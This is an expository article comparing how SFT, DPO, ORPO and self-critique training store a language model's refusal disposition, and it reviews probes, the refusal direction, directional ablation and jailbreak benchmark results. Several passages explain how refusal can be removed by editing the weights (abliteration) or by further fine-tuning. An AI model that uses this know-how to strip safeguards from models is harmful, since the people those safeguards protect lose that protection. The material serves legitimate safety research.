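# Does the training method change how a learned value is stored inside a language model?

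## The training methods, and ways to find a value inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it in two stages. During pre-training, the network learns to continue passages from a very large body of text. During post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, respond in a certain manner and refuse dangerous requests. Much of what people loosely call a model's values comes from post-training.

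Researchers cannot observe a value in a network directly, so they measure dispositions, or stable tendencies to behave in a certain way. They have studied the refusal of harmful requests most, because refusals are easy to provoke and count. Developers can teach refusal by giving a model example answers to imitate, by giving it pairs of better and worse answers, or by having it criticise and rewrite its own answers. Models trained by different methods may refuse equally often but still differ in where in the network they store the disposition, in what form, and in how easily they would lose it.

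*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of Llama-2-7B, an open chat model from Meta. One was the standard version, and the other had extra training on longer refusals, which opened with a neutral overview of the topic and closed with an ethical reason. Both versions refused all 550 harmful questions they were given. The researchers then edited the weights of both to delete a single direction, a fixed pattern in the network's internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. After the edit, the standard version refused 20.7% of the questions and the version with extra training refused 92.7%. The latter's share of coherent answers fell from 100% to 89.1%, while the standard version stayed fully coherent. The experiment shows that models that refuse equally often can differ in how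 well their refusals survive an edit to the weights. It does not show that one training method beats another, because the researchers both changed the wording of the refusals and added a round of training.

The difference matters most for models with public weights, which anyone can download and edit or retrain. It also matters when nobody intends harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies models that lose their refusals after further training on ordinary data with no harmful content.

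### Layers, heads and hidden states

A prompt enters the model as a row of tokens. The model turns each token into a hidden state, which is a vector, or list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B), and passes the hidden states through a stack of layers (32 in the same model). Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions. For the token at position i, in slightly simplified notation:

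a(i) = h(i) + Attention(h(1), …, h(i))

next h(i) = a(i) + MLP(a(i))

After the last layer the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

Attention heads and MLP blocks add to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so a later layer can use a signal that a dozen earlier components produced together. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in the hidden state, and the hidden state's component along that direction measures how strongly that pattern is present. Because the hidden state is a sum, a researcher can remove the pattern by subtracting that component.

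A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterward. The model uses them to compute new hidden states for each prompt. Training leaves a disposition in the weights, but researchers usually look for signs of it in the hidden states.

### The training methods and their losses

Each method adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developers want. In the formulas below, x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to y given x.

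Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. Developers collect prompts, write the answer they want for each (or have another model write it), and train the model to make those answers probable:

SFT loss = −log π(y|x)

The model produces an answer token by token, so the SFT loss is the sum of −log of the probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. No wrong answer appears in the formula. Pre-training minimises the same quantity over general text. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, note that a token-level loss is only an indirect stand-in for qualities of a whole answer, such as safety, unless the examples represent those qualities well. Reasoning-augmented SFT uses the same loss on longer examples, in which the answer first gives reasons why a request is safe or harmful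 and then gives the decision.

Preference optimization uses wrong answers too. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe in three phases. Developers begin with SFT. They then let the resulting model write two answers to each prompt, ask people which is better, and train a separate network, the reward model r, to give the preferred answer y⁺ a higher score than the rejected answer y⁻:

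reward model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the last phase the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model in training has moved from that copy, and β sets the price of moving.

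Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the probabilities of the model itself, as β times log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Writing g(y) = log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) for the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, the loss becomes

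DPO loss = −log σ( β · (g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)) )

At the start of training, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss drops to about 0.626. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable.

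Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, wanted to fold the preference signal into SFT. They had trained a small model, OPT-350M, on preferred answers alone and found that the probability of the rejected answers rose along with them. Their method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), therefore adds a mild penalty:

ORPO loss = SFT loss on y⁺ − λ · log σ( log odds(y⁺|x) − log odds(y⁻|x) )

The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Using the mean keeps long answers from getting lower odds just because of their length. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the ORPO runs with larger models. ORPO needs no reference model, so no term in its loss keeps the model near its starting point.

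Self-critique training differs in where its data comes from. The standard example is constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed at Anthropic (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). It has two phases. In the supervised phase, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to elicit something harmful, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers then instructed the model to point out what was harmful in its answer and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing at random from 16 written principles. Finally, they ran ordinary SFT on a pre-trained model, using the rewritten answers and a set of helpful ones. The new model trains on each prompt and its revised answer without the critiques, so it can learn from the critiques only through their effect on the revisions.

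In the reinforcement learning phase, the model from the supervised phase writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model uses a principle to judge which answer is less harmful. These judgments replace the human labels for harmlessness, but the human labels for helpfulness are still used. Bai and colleagues write that training from this point on is "exactly the same as RLHF". This phase is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

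Constitutional AI has no loss of its own. If a model trained by self-critique stores refusal in an unusual way, the cause must be its prompts, answers or labels, or the order of the training stages. A fair comparison has to separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. For self-critique, this can be done by running the same SFT on the same prompts, once with answers that people wrote and once with answers that the model revised. Comparing SFT with DPO is harder, because DPO requires rejected answers, which SFT does not use. The closest match is to run SFT on the preferred answers from the same pairs used for DPO. RLHF is a further complication because it trains on answers that the model writes during training, whereas DPO and ORPO normally use a fixed dataset.

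Published comparisons often don't fully match the training data across methods. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO on data described as matched. But ORPO needed preference pairs and used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while SFT used 20,000. The reasoning-augmented examples also contained explanations that the plain SFT examples lacked.

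### What "localized" can mean

Researchers often say that safety training leaves refusal localized, or that a better method would distribute it. "Localized" has four senses, each referring to a small number of a different thing.

A disposition is localized in directions when one or a few directions in the hidden states account for it. It is localized in layers when the behaviour depends on a few consecutive layers, and in components when it depends on a handful of attention heads, MLP blocks or single neurons. It is localized in weights when a small share of the network's parameters accounts for it. A disposition is distributed, in any of these senses, when it depends on many directions, layers, components or weights. The effective rank of a change in a weight matrix or in the hidden states measures how widely the change is spread across directions. It is the number of perpendicular directions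 needed to account for a set share of the change.

Researchers have made claims of all four kinds about refusal. Arditi and colleagues found one direction per model that controls it. For components, Nguyen and colleagues cite work that traces safety behaviour to 50 attention heads in Llama models, and other work in which 5% of neurons account for over 90% of the causal effect. For weights, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a specific 3% of them made safety collapse, while changing a random 3% had little effect.

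These findings do not imply one another. Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent edit of the weights can remove their single direction, but the edit has to change every matrix that writes to the hidden state (the embeddings, and the output matrices of attention and MLP blocks in all layers). *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) studied models that take spoken requests. It measured the refusal margin, which is how much more strongly the scores for the first output token favour openers such as "Sorry" over openers such as "Sure". In Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with 28 layers, Foo and Lee removed one direction at one layer at a time. The effect rose from layer 14, peaked at layer 17 and was still about half its maximum at layer 26. Refusal in this model is localized in directions, since removing one at a single layer can change the margin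 substantially, but it extends over nearly half the layers. A claim that a training method "localizes" refusal is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether it means directions, layers or weights.

Redundancy is different from distribution. A disposition is redundant when several parts carry it and any one of them is enough if the others are removed. Suppose that ten components each add one unit to a signal and that the model refuses once the signal reaches a threshold. If the threshold is ten, refusal is distributed but not redundant, because losing any component ends it. If the threshold is one, refusal is just as distributed, but the model still refuses after losing any nine components. Refusal would be both redundant and localized if it depended on only two components, each able to trigger it alone. The threshold matters more for durability than how widely refusal is distributed, so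 evidence that a training method distributes refusal is not by itself evidence that it makes refusal hard to remove.

Real networks show something like redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates. This compensation tends to be partial, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) says it restored about 70% of the lost effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a rival explanation. In a task about completing sentences with names, it finds that the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the disabled part in the intact network. Disabling that part also removes some of the opposition to it, which looks like repair. A surprisingly small effect from disabling a part therefore doesn't prove that the network has a backup for it.

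### Tests for where a disposition sits

The simplest test is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states. A linear probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state and researchers fit the weights w and the offset b on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. A probe that succeeds on new prompts shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this limit in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Foo and Lee found that a linear readout at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly, but removing the direction it relied on had about one seventieth of the effect of the same operation at layer 16. A probe's weights also do not reveal which features drive the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari,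 Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the features best aligned with a truthfulness probe need not be the ones that do.

Probes can also be equally accurate on two models that represent harm differently, which is a weakness when comparing training methods. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied a probe for harmful requests, fitted on a base model, to models derived from it. Accuracy stayed about the same although later training had rotated the underlying direction by up to 35 degrees. On an independent set of prompts, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful, which suggests that they partly respond to vocabulary.

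The refusal direction needs no classifier. Researchers run the model on harmful and on harmless prompts and subtract the averages:

r = mean hidden state on harmful prompts − mean hidden state on harmless prompts

Arditi and colleagues used 128 prompts of each kind. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and every token position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer, then kept the one that worked best both when removed and when added. The cosine of the angle between the refusal directions of two models trained from the same base model measures how closely those directions align after training (1 for identical, 0 for perpendicular). Arditi and colleagues' method returns one direction per layer and position, so it cannot by itself show that there is only one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for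 different types of refusal that share a large component. The result also depends on the prompts. When Foo and Lee used harmless prompts from templates, removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the refusal margin by 7.10. With more natural harmless prompts, the same procedure lowered it by 1.79, so part of the original direction may have reflected the phrasing of the prompts.

Directional ablation tests whether the model depends on a direction. After scaling r to unit length, researchers replace every hidden state h with

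h′ = h − r(r·h)

The product r·h is the component of h along r, which the formula subtracts. If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If refusal drops sharply when researchers remove r, but not when they remove random directions, then refusal depended on r. Arditi and colleagues removed their direction at all layers, which tests whether the model can refuse without it. Foo and Lee removed a direction at single layers, which tests where the model depends on it, but the result can mislead if other layers compensate for the loss. Ablation at layer 8 alone lowered the margin by only 0.10, while ablation at layers 8 to 15 together lowered it by 6.01. Later layers might restore what is removed at layer 8, but layer 15 has a large effect of its own, so the experiment cannot settle this.

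Ablation can also break the model. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that nothing guarantees the network can process the hidden state h′, and reports a model that produced nonsense after the operation. A lower refusal rate can therefore mean that the model is broken, so studies also need to check coherence. A shift in internal scores is even weaker evidence than a drop in refusals. Foo and Lee moved the refusal margin by similar amounts in four models, but the share of refusals that turned into harmful answers ranged from 0% to 75%. If refusal survives ablation, something other than the ablated direction may also carry the disposition, or the researchers may have picked a poor direction.

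Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one the model produced in another run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the steps. Researchers choose two similar prompts that lead to different behaviour, such as a harmful request that the model refuses and a harmless one that it answers. They run the model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on the other while overwriting a chosen head, MLP block or layer with the saved values, and see how the output changes. Copying from the harmful run into the harmless run tests whether the component is sufficient for refusal, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads is enough to trigger refusal, overwriting one with its harmless activation changes nothing, so both look unimportant, although copying either one into the harmless run produces a refusal. If both heads are needed, copying one into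 the harmless run does nothing, but overwriting one in the harmful run stops the refusal. A study that patches in only one direction will miss one of these arrangements.

Patching results are established only for the prompts in the study and for whatever differs between them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes another risk, which arises when patching a single direction instead of a whole component. The direction may combine a part that differs between the two prompts but does not affect later layers with a part that can affect later layers but normally plays no role in the behaviour. The patch then changes the output as hoped, but through a route the model does not ordinarily use.

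Fine-tuning removal measures how much further training it takes to make a disposition disappear, without examining the model's internals. Researchers train the finished model on harmful examples, or on harmless ones unrelated to safety, and track the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer. The test directly addresses durability, and it can compare training methods cleanly if the models start out alike. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) trained versions of the same chat model, which had no prior safety training, on different safety data and then measured how well each held up. The test does not show where refusal was stored, because the same rate of loss could come from a single fragile component or from small changes throughout the model. The result also depends on the new data and on when it is measured. *The Geometry of Alignment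 Collapse* describes models that stay stable for several training steps and then fail abruptly, so two models that look equally durable at one checkpoint may differ greatly soon after.

Results also depend on what researchers count. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same models during further training for compliance with harmful requests and for harmful content, and the compliance scores were generally higher. The two can differ because a model might answer a question about making explosives with a few remarks on mining regulations, which is not a refusal but gives no dangerous help.

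## What the training losses predict

Training lowers a loss in small steps, and the gradient of the loss determines the direction of each step. If SFT and DPO pushed a model's hidden states in very different directions, we would have reason to expect them to store refusal differently. For a single next-token choice, we can derive both pushes exactly in a few lines of algebra, and they are closely related. It is harder to work out what happens over whole answers, or how the weights produce the push.

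### The push at a single token

Let h be the last hidden state at the position where the model chooses its next token, after the rescaling that most models apply at this point. Every token t in the vocabulary has an output vector e(t) with as many numbers as h. The token's score is the dot product e(t)·h, and its probability is

π(t) = exp(e(t)·h) / Z

where Z is the sum of these exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Write e₊ for the output vector of the preferred token and e₋ for that of the rejected one. Both probabilities have the same Z, which cancels when we subtract their logarithms:

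log π(+) − log π(−) = (e₊ − e₋)·h

The reference model is frozen, so its own gap between the two tokens is a constant, c. The DPO loss becomes −log σ(m), with m = β((e₊ − e₋)·h − c). The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), and the chain rule gives

gradient of the DPO loss = −β(1 − σ(m)) (e₊ − e₋)

Training moves against the gradient, so DPO pushes h along e₊ − e₋. The prompt affects the strength of the push, through m, but not its direction. The factor multiplying e₊ − e₋ is β/2 at the start of training and shrinks towards zero as the model learns the pair.

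The SFT loss on the same preferred token is −log π(+), or −e₊·h + log Z. The derivative of log Z is the average of all output vectors, weighted by their current probabilities. Calling this average ē,

gradient of the SFT loss = −(e₊ − ē)

SFT therefore pushes h along e₊ − ē. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same contrast for the token scores, where DPO has a scaling factor for the whole answer and a "negative gradient" that pushes the rejected answer down.

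Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0) for the preferred token, (0, 1) for the rejected one and (−1, 0) for a third. At h = (0, 0) each token has probability 1/3, so ē is (0, 1/3). SFT pushes h along (1, −1/3) and DPO pushes it along (1, −1). These directions are about 27 degrees apart (cosine 0.89).

The angle between the SFT and DPO pushes depends on how the model spreads probability over the tokens other than the preferred one. The SFT push equals the sum of π(t)(e₊ − e(t)) over all tokens, so it moves h away from each alternative in proportion to that alternative's probability. If the rejected token has nearly all of the remaining probability, SFT and DPO push in almost the same direction. This could happen with refusal, if a model splits nearly all of its probability between "Sorry" and "Sure".

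In the same example, with λ = 0.25, the ORPO push is about (1.19, −0.52), which has a cosine above 0.99 with the SFT push and 0.93 with the DPO push. Reinforcement learning also uses the SFT push, e(y) − ē, but y is a token that the model itself wrote, and the push is multiplied by a number that is positive when the answer earned more reward than expected and negative when it earned less.

DPO can also lower its loss while making the preferred token less likely, which SFT cannot do. If we add a fourth token with output vector (1, −1) to the example, DPO still pushes h along (1, −1), which favours the new token even more than the preferred one. By the time h reaches (2, −2), the preferred token's probability has fallen from 25% to 12% and the fourth token's has risen to 88%. The DPO loss has still fallen, because the rejected token's probability fell by a larger factor than the preferred token's.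 SFT would have pushed h away from the fourth token's vector as that token's probability grew, since ē includes that vector.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) found this effect in real models. They used DPO to train OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while that of "Yes" rose. In a larger experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate did not drop when they removed the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar hidden states. Their theory, like the derivation above, treats hidden states as numbers that training can adjust freely. But in a real network, training can adjust them only by changing weights that every prompt shares.

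### Whole answers and the weights behind them

The formula e₊ − e₋ describes a choice between two tokens in the same context. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out that for longer answers it holds exactly only at the first token where the two answers differ. Earlier tokens are identical, so their contributions cancel. Later tokens have different contexts and so different hidden states. Each later token of the preferred answer therefore gets an SFT push, and each later token of the rejected answer gets an SFT push in reverse, all multiplied by the same factor β(1 − σ(m)). If a refusal and a harmful answer differ from the first word, the SFT formula describes every position after the first.

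Jafari and colleagues also note that the direction changes with the pair of tokens. Preferring "Sorry" to "Sure" gives a different direction from preferring "Paris" to "Lyon". The algebra therefore does not imply that DPO moves all prompts the same way.

The cancellation of shared tokens does suggest a difference in the weights. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) compared the gradients of the two losses with respect to all the weights of five models, which had 124 million to 9 billion parameters. In each model, more than 90% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for SFT. They suggest that this explains earlier findings that preference training and reinforcement learning change few weights. They also found that DPO comes to depend on a minority of the training pairs, because the factor 1 − σ(m) shrinks for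 pairs the model already gets right. After three passes through 1,000 pairs, the 10% of pairs with the largest factors accounted for 52% of the factors' total in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

This may matter less for refusal than the percentages suggest. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the cancellation depends on the two answers sharing tokens, and a refusal shares few with a harmful answer. Their DPO gradients also include the factor β, while their SFT gradients do not, so if β is below one, using the same absolute cut-off for "near zero" for both would exaggerate the contrast. A small gradient also does not guarantee a small change, because commonly used optimizers rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

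They also measured how much training on one goal would interfere with another. In two small GPT-2 models, interference between helpfulness and harmlessness, or between helpfulness and a second preference dataset, was 11 to 35 times lower with DPO than with SFT. If this holds in larger models, later preference training on an unrelated goal should disturb a refusal less when the model learned it through DPO. We can infer little from this about later SFT on harmful examples, because the second gradient would then come from SFT.

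### The claim that DPO changes behaviour but not belief

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (*D-STEER*, 2025) base a much broader claim on e₊ − e₋. They argue that DPO steers hidden states along one direction and leaves the model's concepts unchanged, so it teaches a model "how to behave, not what to believe". A disposition learned this way would be shallow and easy to reverse.

Llama-2-7B was trained on two public preference datasets, with β = 1 and the output vectors frozen. The shift for each held-out prompt was the trained model's last hidden state minus the original model's. These shifts were nearly parallel, and their cosines with the average shift peaked between 0.92 and 0.96.

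They then added the preference direction to the original model's hidden states. Up to a moderate strength, this improved the model's ratings from an automatic judge and made its answers less toxic, but at higher strengths the answers drifted away from the request. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's hidden states had the opposite effect, and at full strength the model behaved almost like the original.

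Finally, they collected the shifts in a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the change lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The second value was typically less than a tenth of the first. Shifts in layers 22 to 30 were also close to rank one, meaning a single direction accounted for nearly all of the change.

The subtraction experiment adds little to the finding that the shifts are parallel. If every shift is close to the average, subtracting the average returns the last hidden state to roughly where it started. With the output vectors frozen, the probabilities then return to roughly their original values. Any training method that produces near-parallel shifts would give the same result.

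SFT can produce such shifts too, and Raina and colleagues did not train an SFT model for comparison. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on example answers. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one task the model learned to always pick the cautious option, or always the risky one, without being told which was which. The researchers recorded what the added matrices contributed at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the contributions lay along a single line, although the matrices could have used up to 64 directions. For the cautious model, the output vectors closest to this direction included those for "cautious" and "lowering". SFT had taught the model something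 much closer to a value than a choice of words, by adding a nearly constant vector.

A second SFT experiment shows that two shifts with a high cosine similarity can affect behavior very differently. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how often Llama-3.1-8B followed a cue planted in the prompt. Adding the average shift from SFT at one early layer raised the rate from 0.18 to about 0.87. Another SFT shift, taken from generic prompts, had a cosine of about 0.7 with the first but raised the rate only to 0.28.

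Near-parallel shifts can also differ between prompts. A cosine of 0.94 with the average means that about 12% of a shift's squared length lies in other directions. This remainder could matter a great deal for refusal. Adding a constant vector to the last hidden state changes each token's score by a fixed amount, whatever the prompt, so it multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by the same factor for harmful and harmless requests. If the factor is 20, odds of 1 to 1 on a harmful request become 20 to 1, while odds of 1 to 10,000 on a harmless one become 1 to 500. The constant vector produces selective refusal here only because the original model already gave the two requests different odds. If it had not, DPO would have to create the difference through the part of the shift that varies between prompts.

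We also can't tell from the direction at the last layer which layers produced the change. Every layer adds to the hidden state, so the last hidden state would be the same whether one layer supplied the whole shift or thirty layers each supplied a thirtieth. Likewise, a near-rank-one shift at layer 25 could have been added at layer 10. Even the direction inside the network can vary. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same task in five separate runs, the vectors had low cosine similarities with one another. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) also proves that adding vectors and changing weights can express different functions, so a vector that reproduces the effect of training need not match what training did to the weights.

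"Belief" is the weakest part of the argument, because Raina and colleagues did not measure it. They measured behaviour by scoring the quality, toxicity, truthfulness and wording of answers. To test for belief in any useful sense, they would have needed to check whether a model applies a principle consistently across paraphrases and unfamiliar cases, or whether its stated reasons affect its decisions. They recommend such tests at the end of the paper. They do show that a large part of DPO's effect on the last hidden state was the same for all prompts. Some of this shared effect may have nothing to do with values, since training a raw pre-trained model on conversations also teaches it to sound like an assistant.

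Jafari and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that the DPO loss itself forces a single fixed shift. They used DPO to train small additions to the attention layers on data covering many concepts, from output languages to styles of argument. They then compared the resulting shifts with a standard fixed direction for each of 150 concepts. The shifts matched well for global changes, such as switching language, and less well for concepts that depend on context, such as argument framing. They note that a poor match with this direction does not rule out some other fixed direction. If the pattern extends to values, a single vector might capture a blanket habit of caution but not the weighing of a request's benefits against its risks.

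### How much of a reinforcement-learning gain fits in one vector

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, tested more directly how much fixed vectors can do. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a mathematical result or running code. After training a model this way, they froze a copy of the original model and added one trainable vector to the output of each layer from 5 to 20. Each vector stayed the same for every prompt and token. They then trained only these vectors to make the copy imitate the reinforcement-learned model. For Qwen3-4B, the vectors contained 40,960 numbers in total, about one for every 100,000 weights in the model.

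The vectors recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks, which included mathematics, science, code and instruction following. They did much worse at imitating models that had not been trained by reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the distance between teacher and student rather than to the training method. The models trained by reinforcement learning had started from the same original model and stayed close to it. When the gap between teacher and student was small, fixed vectors, LoRA and full training performed about equally well. The fixed vectors fell behind as the gap grew. An SFT model that stays close to its starting point might therefore be as easy to imitate as one trained by reinforcement learning.

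The effect of depth fits poorly with the idea of a simple push near the output. Fixed vectors worked well in low and middle layers but poorly in the last ones, where letting their strength vary from token to token improved them. The late vectors favoured words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", yet they worked less well than the effective middle-layer vectors, which favoured no recognisable group of output tokens. Later layers can turn a constant vector added early into different effects on different prompts, but few or no layers remain to do this for a vector added at the end.

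There can also be more than one effective vector. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on science questions, the first set of vectors reached 67.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained further sets, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and the eighth still reached 62.0%. Many directions can therefore produce the behaviour, but the trained model may not use them all. The study did not cover RLHF or any learned value, so its relevance to refusal is indirect.

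### Predictions that experiments can check

Since the losses push the model in such similar ways, training with SFT or DPO on the same prompts and preferred answers should change the refusal direction in related but not identical ways. ORPO should stay close to SFT at the usual small values of λ. A large gap between SFT and ORPO would suggest that the data differed or that the gap came from how the weights produce the push.

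If Raina and colleagues are right that DPO is unusually shallow, its changes should have a lower effective rank than those of SFT on matched data. Researchers can measure effective rank directly, but the algebra gives no reason to expect it to be lower for DPO. Their account also implies that restoring the original weights in the upper layers alone should undo most of what DPO taught, while restoring only the lower layers should undo little.

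Sasaki and Sato's analysis predicts that DPO makes more concentrated changes to the weights than SFT does when the preferred and rejected answers share much of their text. The difference should shrink when one answer is a refusal and the other complies.

Directional ablation should easily remove refusal wherever one direction carries it, whether the model was trained with SFT or DPO. If refusal survives in one of these models, another direction may be enough to produce it. The perpendicular vectors that Cai and colleagues found suggest this explanation, which would need to be tested.

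A refusal trained with DPO might be more durable than one trained with SFT. At a single token, the SFT gradient falls to about 1% of its full strength once the preferred token has a probability of 99%, which is a log-odds of 4.6. With β = 0.1, the DPO factor 1 − σ(m) falls to 1% only after the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected tokens has widened by 46. DPO can therefore keep widening the gap long after SFT has nearly stopped, and a wider gap should take more training to reverse. In practice the advantage may be small, because DPO spreads the gap over all the tokens of an answer and developers usually stop training well before the gradient gets that small.

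## An experiment that compares three training objectives

Based on the algebra, we would expect ORPO to leave a refusal direction close to the one that SFT leaves. Nguyen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They trained each of three models with SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO, and compared the refusal directions in the nine resulting models. For all three original models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. SFT and reasoning-augmented SFT use the same loss and differ only in the answers that the model imitates, so the clearest contrast in the experiment comes from the training data rather than the objective.

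### Nine models and their training data

Nguyen and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They started from base models, which have only been pre-trained, so that no company's own safety training would affect the comparison. They trained all of each model's weights, went through the data three times, and aimed to keep settings such as the learning rate the same. They gave the ORPO penalty a weight of 0.1.

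Qwen3-8B may have been a less clean starting point. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a reasoning model, and they turned its thinking mode on for reasoning-augmented SFT and off for the other two methods. Before they trained the models, Qwen3-8B refused 17.2% of a set of harmless prompts, while Gemma refused 0.4%.

The SFT data came from *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026). It combined 16,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset with 4,000 safety examples from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts and answers. For the reasoning-augmented version, Hu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a chain of reasoning between each question and its answer. For a harmful question, the reasoning explains why it is harmful and why the model should refuse. For an ordinary question, it explains why the question is safe and then works towards the answer. All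 20,000 examples in the reasoning version contain an explicit safety judgment, whereas the plain version teaches refusal through its 4,000 safety examples.

Those extra judgments may matter a lot. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B only on ordinary instructions, with no refusals. Adding reasoning to these examples cut the average attack success rate from 33.6% to 16.4%. When both datasets included refusals, adding reasoning cut it from 9.2% to 5.4%.

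Nguyen and colleagues built the separate set of 11,179 prompts for ORPO from the original BeaverTails data. Their description suggests that this set contained no Alpaca instructions. If so, ORPO trained only on safety examples, and on nearly three times as many of them as SFT. At 128 examples per update, SFT made about 470 updates and ORPO about 260.

The experiment did not include online reinforcement learning, because its data could not have been matched, or DPO and self-critique training. ORPO is the only preference method in the study, and its training update at a single token is nearly the same as SFT's when the penalty is this small. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether preference optimization in general makes a model store refusal differently.

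### Attack success and over-refusal

Nguyen and colleagues tested each model on 2,000 adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. They also used 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, which presents harmful requests directly or through standard tricks, such as role-play or removing the vowels. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to check whether the answers were harmful. To measure over-refusal, they gave the models 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, many of which sound dangerous, and searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot". The table gives the results in percent, and lower is better in every column.

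| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | reasoning-augmented SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma | none | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | reasoning-augmented SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
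| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen | none | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | reasoning-augmented SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

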